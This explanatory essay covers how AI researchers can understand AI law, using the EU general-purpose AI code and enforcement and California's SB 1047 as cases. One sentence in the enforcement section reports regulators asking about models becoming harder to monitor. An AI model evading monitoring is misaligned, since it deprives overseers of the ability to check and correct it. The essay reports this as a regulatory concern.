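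The charge of vagueness has become easier to assess. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines only one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, which requires a company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is working. The report applies the standard tools of legal interpretation, reading the commitment by the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and its purpose. It finds that the measure defining the four roles most needs clarification, and ends with a checklist for companies.

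Experts wrote the code to explain the Act, and fifteen months later the Commission published a legal analysis explaining the code. The chairs had good reason to avoid a rigid organisation chart, since large and small companies can't divide up these roles in the same way. They borrowed the roles from other safety-critical industries, where people already know what "risk owner" means. Engineers at an AI company may not know, and a lawyer on the drafting team might have asked for definitions.

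### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the code in 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work corresponds to the code.

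Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second point has some basis, since the code's rule on outside evaluators isn't in Article 55. But it is a weaker objection to a voluntary code, because Meta can ignore anything in it that the Act doesn't require. Meta still has to meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how it does so. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek aren't on the list of signatories either.

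Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. It isn't obvious that the Act allows this. Article 56 lets providers of models without systemic risk limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which amounts to signing only the transparency and copyright chapters, but it has no matching rule for a company that wants only the safety chapter. A strict reader could infer that the legislature permitted one kind of partial signature and no other. The Commission nevertheless accepted xAI's signature and requires the company to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Nobody has much reason to challenge this, so the courts may never settle the question.

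### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged but rewrote the paragraph of Article 56 on how a code gets its legal effect. Under the original version, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether a code was adequate. Separately, the Commission could "approve" a code by a formal act and give it "general validity" across the EU.

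Articles 53 and 55 refer to an "approved code of practice", and for a year it was unclear which procedure this meant. The wording suggested the formal act, because only the clause on that act used the verb "approve", and the Commission once took the same view in its FAQ. But in guidelines published eight days after the code, the Commission said that a finding of adequacy was enough. The AI Office and the Board made that finding on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began.

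The Omnibus abolished the formal act, so the Commission can no longer give a code general validity. It also made the Commission responsible for judging adequacy, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Recital 41 confirms that providers can rely on a code "assessed as adequate". But Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although Article 56 no longer provides for approval. The recital also cites Article 54(2) as one of the clauses that let providers rely on codes, but the reference should almost certainly be to Article 55(2).

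Errors of this kind are a good reason to check cross-references. They don't show that someone lacked legal training, since professional drafters wrote these texts. Readers can also easily mistake an old version for the current one. In a plain-text copy of *Article 56*, the new paragraph runs into the one it replaced, with no mark between them, so someone who reads to the end would wrongly conclude that the Commission can still give a code general validity.

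Even after the changes, the Commission can write binding common rules to replace a code that the AI Office finds inadequate. This threat gave providers a reason to cooperate with the chairs in 2025, and it also applies to future versions of the code.

### Enforcement and the scientific panel

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, get access to a model, order safeguards, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. Models already on sale when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*) and keeps the stronger powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

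The AI Office still moved quickly to formal questions, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler writes that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

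The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for inspecting models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run. Using these powers takes skilled people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In an open letter supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, three policy groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and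 test results.

The Act provides some help through a scientific panel of independent experts, which didn't exist when the chairs wrote the code. The panel advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risk. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, both of whom have spent years on AI risk and policy. The Commission normally has to advertise for outside evaluators, but it can appoint panel members to that role directly.

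Evaluators must be independent of AI companies, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could conflict with the code's safety chapter, which encourages signatories to hire the few organisations that can test frontier models. If signatories do so, those contracts will count against the organisations when the Commission looks for its own evaluators. The rule doesn't ban them, so the Commission can weigh their experience against their ties to the companies.

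The panel can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. After an alert, or on its own initiative, the Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as those above that threshold, and its provider then takes on the duties in Article 55. This power helps the EU avoid the problem with fixed computing thresholds that Anthropic's figures revealed in California. An alert must give facts and reasons, and it must rest on one of two grounds: that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel's members, whom the Commission chose for their scientific expertise, therefore have to relate their test results to the wording of the Act.

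## Getting legal help and learning the law

Researchers who want to comment on a bill can get help with the law in ways that take from an evening to several years. Most start with someone else's guide to the bill. Guides to SB 1047 were free and often detailed, but many of the best-known came from people who had already taken a side.

### Reading guides

Mowshowitz published his guide on 20 August 2024, two days before the last amendments. It explains the bill at several levels of detail, from a few sentences to a clause-by-clause reading with long quotations. Mowshowitz openly supported the bill and repeatedly labelled objections to it a "False Claim".

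Mowshowitz's shortest summary made the bill seem milder than it was. In it, he wrote that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation caused or materially enabled critical harm. The clause he quotes in his long version allowed a fine for a violation that injured one person, damaged property or posed an imminent risk. He also told readers that the bill's opening declarations "don't matter", although a court could have used them to interpret an ambiguous phrase.

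The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* has no named author and ends with a list of reassuring points, such as developers' freedom to choose how they carry out their safety plans. It contains several small errors. It says cluster operators had to check whether customers intended to "deploy" a covered model, an outdated word that the California Chamber of Commerce also used in an article against the bill. Two other errors make the bill look less strict. The summary tells developers that they "should" consider official guidance, where the bill used "shall", and it gives the fine for cluster operators as $50,000 per violation, though the fine for later violations could reach $100,000.

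The psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten explained the bill to a general audience in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He explained perjury well, because he signs medical forms under penalty of perjury and knows that a wrong diagnosis won't send him to jail. But he described "reasonable assurance" as having "jumped through the right number of hoops", which leaves out the main point, that the developer needed good grounds for confidence in the result.

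Opponents wrote guides too. *Block SB 1047*, which makes its case in a sentence, a paragraph and an essay, called one of the sponsors "an extremist organization" and claimed that the bill was designed to harm AI research instead of focusing on malicious use, though much of the bill was about malicious use, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Dean Ball called the bill "fundamentally flawed" in the subtitle of *SB 1047 is Amended*.

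A partisan guide does less damage if it quotes the text, because readers can check the author's claims. EU law now has a less partisan alternative. In early 2026 the University of Cambridge and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, began to publish a commentary on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to LawAI, the contributors set out the strongest arguments on each side of an ambiguous provision and say when they prefer one reading. The project needs a dozen outside contributors and a team of editors. Few state bills will get such a commentary, especially if they change as fast as SB 1047 did.

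### Asking a language model

In his guide, Mowshowitz quoted an explanation of "reasonable care" by Anthropic's model Claude and recommended that readers ask a language model their own questions. The explanation was sound. It described the standard as balancing costs against benefits and requiring more care when the risks are greater. It also described industry practice as a common benchmark, but omitted that a court can find a whole industry careless.

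AI tools have had mixed results in tests of accuracy on legal questions. A Stanford team led by Varun Magesh reported in 2025 that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that ChatGPT and three specialist products scored between 74% and 78% on legal research questions, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. Both tests covered existing law. A pending bill has no court decisions for a model to misquote, but the model must still identify whose duties a clause describes.

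In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to turn four English legal statements into code. Three of the programs ran and looked correct but contained the wrong rule. Two of those three put the obligation on the wrong people, though in one of them GPT-4's own comments described the right result.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably do much better. Four statements are also far too few to give an error rate. But Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer signed a letter with a similar mistake about who had duties under SB 1047. A confident error like this is hard to catch without rereading the clause.

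LawAI has suggested, in a sample clause, how accurate an AI system should be before a law relies on it. Under the clause, a rule on exporting risky models would take effect only once an automated system could identify the models the rule covered, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, for no more than $10,000 per check. A researcher who only wants to understand a bill can accept a higher error rate if they ask the AI to quote the passage behind each claim and then check the quotation.

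The model also needs the right text. When Mowshowitz copied SB 1047, the words the legislature had struck out appeared as ordinary text. He tried to delete them all, but the definition of "full shutdown" in his copy still reads "any all of the following", with the old word next to its replacement. A language model given only that passage could not reliably tell which word the legislature had kept.

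### Consulting a lawyer

A lawyer's answer is more useful if the researcher brings a whole clause and a set of facts instead of a single term. For example, leogao asked the law professor about "materially contribute", which wasn't the wording of SB 1047's general test. A better question would be what the Attorney General would have to prove about a company that published a model if a stranger stripped out its safeguards for $200 and a criminal used the modified model to shut down a hospital.

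Several follow-up questions are worth asking:

- Which of these words have courts already interpreted, and in what kind of case?
- How would a lawyer for the other side read the clause?
- What is the lawyer assuming about the technology?
- Does the answer depend on which version of the bill is in force?

Specialist lawyers often charge several hundred dollars an hour, including for time spent reading legislation that is new to them. Researchers who plan to sign the same letter could share the fee and publish the advice, which would also let opponents check it.

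If a bill's sponsor recommends the lawyer, as one did for leogao, the advice may be honest but skewed, because a sponsor is unlikely to recommend someone who thinks the bill is badly drafted. Researchers can put the same question to a lawyer recommended by the bill's opponents. If the two lawyers agree on what a phrase means, that reading is probably safe to repeat in public.

Opponents also relied on their own side for analysis. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng referred readers to Context Fund, which opposed the bill, for more on "reasonableness". He also reported that a senior lawyer in California's government had studied the bill carefully and found it hard to understand. His account is second-hand, but it's a useful warning that a lawyer may not have a clear answer.

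Law schools are another source of advice. On 4 September 2024, the press office of a San Francisco law school offered professors who could explain the arguments for and against the bill (UC Law SF's *Unpacking California’s AI Safety Legislation* (2024)). By then it was a week too late to change the text, but the offer was still useful to someone writing to Newsom, who had until the end of the month to decide.

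Legislators also get free legal help from groups with interests of their own. The Center for AI Policy, whose purpose was to promote laws against catastrophic risk, offered in *Bill Endorsements* to review draft legislation on any AI-related topic and discreetly suggest edits. LawAI drafts model laws, reviews proposals and briefs legislative staff. It describes itself as independent and politically unaffiliated, but it also has policy positions. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of the EU code, whose chairs and vice-chairs were not lawyers.

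A consultation mostly corrects the mistakes the researcher thinks to ask about. Even after talking to the professor, leogao overstated what a safety protocol had to show. A lawyer who reads the whole draft of a letter or post is more likely to catch such an error than one who answers two questions.

### Red-teaming a bill

AI companies often have testers attack a model before release to find out how people might misuse it. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Chilson (2024) proposed testing bills the same way. The tester imagines someone who wants to abuse the law and looks for wording that would let them. Chilson thought this might matter even more for laws than for software, because engineers can usually fix a model quickly, while a legislature may take years to fix a statute.

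Chilson's method starts with incentives. A prosecutor gains from winning big cases, and a company may settle even when it believes the law is on its side, because fighting is expensive. He had seen this at the Federal Trade Commission, where most consumer protection cases end in settlements, often with conditions that last 20 years. A researcher can therefore be right about how a court would read a clause and still underestimate what an official could get a company to accept.

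Chilson's main example is set in 2030. A small subcontractor uses a large AI model to check a security company's code, but the check misses an error, and the faulty update stops millions of computers from starting. It causes $400 million of damage, and one person suffers kidney damage when a home dialysis machine fails. A prosecutor then brings a case against the model's wealthy developer. The damage is below the bill's $500 million threshold, so the prosecutor argues that it is of "comparable severity" and uses the disaster as evidence of carelessness.

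The bill's catch-all for other grave harms was vague enough to allow that argument, but the prosecutor would not have needed to show that $400 million counted as a critical harm, because the state could seek a fine for a violation that damaged property. The difficult part would have been proving that the developer had broken a duty and that this led to the faulty update. Chilson also suggested that the bill might apply to the subcontractor, which had probably fine-tuned the model. That is unlikely, because the subcontractor would have become a developer only by spending over $10 million on computing, and it was a small company without much money.

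In another example, officials who want to stop AI development use the bill without waiting for an accident. They might issue guidance that rules out open models, or put provisions dropped from the bill into the rules on audits. The guidance would have had little force, because developers only had to consider it. The audit rules were a more serious concern because they would have been binding, although a court could have struck down any that had little to do with auditing. Chilson was wrong to write that the state could redefine the bill's thresholds "without clear limits", because the agency couldn't change the $100 million minimum.

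He accused many supporters of having no interest in this kind of testing, which was unfair to some of them. In spring 2024 Mowshowitz had asked people on Twitter for objections, which he answered in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, where he also proposed changes to the bill. The June amendments partly matched his suggestion on derivative models, though his work may not have been the reason.

A good red team would include people from both sides, because they worry about different abuses. Chilson concentrated on overzealous officials, while a supporter might have looked harder for ways that companies could avoid the law. Engineers could test definitions as they test code, with cases just above and below each threshold. If someone had tested the definition of a derivative with a $1 million fine-tune, they would have found the gap in section 22602(f)(3) in minutes. The whole exercise takes several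 people a few days. Chilson announced a programme and asked for volunteers, and one of his readers suggested that a non-partisan foundation should do the work.

### Shared vocabularies

Computer scientists and lawyers can misunderstand each other over a word that both professions use. In July 2023, about forty people from the two fields met for a day of discussions at the first Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw) in Honolulu. Cooper and colleagues reported that participants sometimes used the same term in different ways without realising it.

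| Term | In machine learning | How lawyers or other outsiders may understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | An early, general-purpose stage of training | Preparing data before training starts |
| Harm | Any bad outcome | A specific legal concept that can decide whether someone has a claim |
| Memorization | Storing training data closely enough to reproduce it, as measured by precise tests | Deliberate learning by heart, or copying an artist's style |

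"Pre-training" is especially confusing in a discussion of SB 1047, because many of the bill's duties applied before training began. Chilson wrote that early versions made developers certify a model's safety "pre-training", and Mowshowitz contrasted "pre-deployment" tests with "pre-training" ones. Both meant "before training", but an engineer could easily take them to mean the first stage of training itself and get the deadline wrong.

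Cooper and colleagues proposed a shared glossary and published a first version. They left out a definition of privacy, a subject that fills whole volumes. They also recommended using metaphors, even imperfect ones, because seeing where a metaphor fails can be instructive. For example, an actor memorises a script on purpose, but a model processes a passage it memorises in the same way as the rest of its training data. A reader who notices this difference is less likely to assume that the model, or its developer, meant to copy the passage.

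*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) has a glossary of legal terms for computer scientists. The paper discusses how to design AI systems that follow legal rules and use legal methods of reasoning. Its team of lawyers and technical researchers includes Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, who helped write the EU code, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group.

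A glossary takes little time to read, but it gives only a word's usual meaning, and a bill can define the word differently, as SB 1047 did with "fine-tuning". There seems to be no study of whether glossaries reduce mistakes about the law.

### Computer science and law as a research field

Some researchers go further and work in both fields. The Symposium on Computer Science and Law began in 2019, and Feigenbaum and Weitzner treat the "and" in its name as a logical operator, so a paper has to combine rigorous computer science with rigorous legal analysis of a problem that interests both fields. A paper that only applies machine learning to legal documents belongs at another conference.

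The new result can come entirely from combining law and computer science. Police with a valid warrant may legally search a phone, and in the United States it is legal to sell encryption that only the user can undo. Nobody has shown how to give police access without weakening security for everyone else. Many experts think it would be extremely difficult, but nobody has proved it impossible. In 2018 Australia passed a law requiring companies to help police decrypt data unless doing so would create "systemic" vulnerabilities. Feigenbaum and Weitzner describe this law as a response to earlier research in the field. Lawyers and computer scientists now have to work out together what counts as systemic.

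Another of their examples breaks generative AI into eight stages, from the creation of the original works to the alignment of the finished model. Companies and users make choices at different stages that can affect who infringes copyright, which a court could miss if it treated "the AI" as a single product.

This approach takes years and can be risky for a career, because candidates in new, interdisciplinary fields often find it harder to get tenure. But it led to Cohen and Nissim's proof that an EU advisory body was wrong about k-anonymity, perhaps the clearest example of a corrected error. They needed to understand both the privacy rule and the mathematics to find the mistake.

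### Courses and fellowships

A law course for computer scientists is a smaller commitment. Georgetown's law school and MIT, for example, have run a joint course in which law students and engineers drafted privacy bills together. Students who draft together have to defend each definition to someone from the other field, which teaches them something that lectures may not.

Fellowships place researchers in the legislatures and agencies that write and carry out laws. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the best-known programme since 1973. Its fellows are mainly scientists with doctorates, who usually spend a year in Congress or a federal agency.

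TechCongress does something similar for technologists. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows in Congress, and 35 of them had become full-time congressional staff or were about to (TechCongress, *From Fellows to Staffers*, 2025). Its 2026 group has 15 fellows, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* mentions AI in describing the work of nine of them. The group began with an orientation on how Congress works and then joined the offices of members or committees from both parties. This is close to the immersion among specialists that Collins and Evans consider necessary for interactional expertise.

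The Horizon Fellowship places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It pays for one or two years of full-time work and provides policy training and mentors. Its organisers value knowledge and ability more than formal credentials, and past fellows include engineers, data scientists and lawyers, according to the fellowship's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026). Competition for such places can be intense. The Federation of American Scientists chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants, according to the title of its announcement, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

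LawAI mostly trains lawyers in AI, rather than AI researchers in law. Its seasonal fellowships received 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 the year before. Applicants for the tracks on US and EU law generally need legal training. A third track, on new legal ideas, is open to computer scientists, but most successful applicants know the law of at least one major jurisdiction well. Those who want to do technical research must find their own technical supervisor (LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*). The programme pays fellows $2,000 a week in Washington or £1,000 a week in Cambridge, plus extra money for relocation.

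Fellowships also raise questions about independence. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supported AI safety groups, was funding Horizon's fellows. It also reported that large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, were helping to fund a group of AI fellows in Congress through AAAS. Neither report proves that a fellow changed a bill to please a donor, but a congressional office should know who pays the fellows it gets for free.

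The published results mostly cover careers and satisfaction. About 27% of TechCongress fellows became congressional staff. Two of LawAI's former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and three more people from its programmes were due to join in 2026. Fellows on LawAI's EU track gave an average score of 9.6 when asked how likely they were to recommend it (LawAI). These figures suggest that the programmes help people get policy jobs, but they don't measure whether the resulting laws contain fewer mistakes. Comparing bills from offices with and without fellows wouldn't settle that question either, because an office that asks for a technologist probably already takes more care over technology.

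### How much AI researchers know about law

There appears to be no published survey or test of AI researchers' legal knowledge. The closest thing is an informal survey Mowshowitz heard about, in which only about 25% of people were confident that the state could not lower SB 1047's $100 million threshold. He didn't say who or how many people took part, or how the organiser phrased the question. Cooper and colleagues observed that many technologists at GenLaw didn't know that "harm" had a specific legal importance, but people who choose to attend a workshop on law are not typical.

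A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could read a bill's definitions and decide whether the bill covers each of several imaginary companies. Giving the same cases to lawyers and language models would show which mistakes come from a lack of legal training and which from a badly written bill. Retesting some of the researchers after a course, or with a glossary, would provide the missing evidence on whether these remedies work.

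### Leaving law to the lawyers

Some people may conclude that researchers should stay out of legal questions altogether. Lawyers spend years learning to read statutes, and a famous scientist who misreads a bill in public can mislead many people. Researchers on both sides of the SB 1047 debate made basic mistakes about duties and penalties.

But lawyers and legislators similarly misjudge technology. Feigenbaum and Weitzner cite Sarah Scheffler's work on American state laws that require websites to check visitors' ages. She argues that reliable online checks are extremely difficult and that requiring them would seriously threaten privacy and security. Feigenbaum and Weitzner see this as part of a pattern in which politicians tell engineers to "just do it" without asking whether it is possible. A lawyer can say what such a law requires, but needs an engineer to explain what would happen to the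 identity documents that websites collect.

Legal training also doesn't prevent misreadings. Mark Lemley, a law professor, misunderstood the final shutdown duty, and Chilson was wrong about the thresholds despite being both a lawyer and a computer scientist. The case for leaving law to lawyers is strongest when a researcher announces what a clause means after reading only a summary, and much weaker when a researcher tells a committee what a safety test can and can't detect and asks its lawyers whether the clause requires more.
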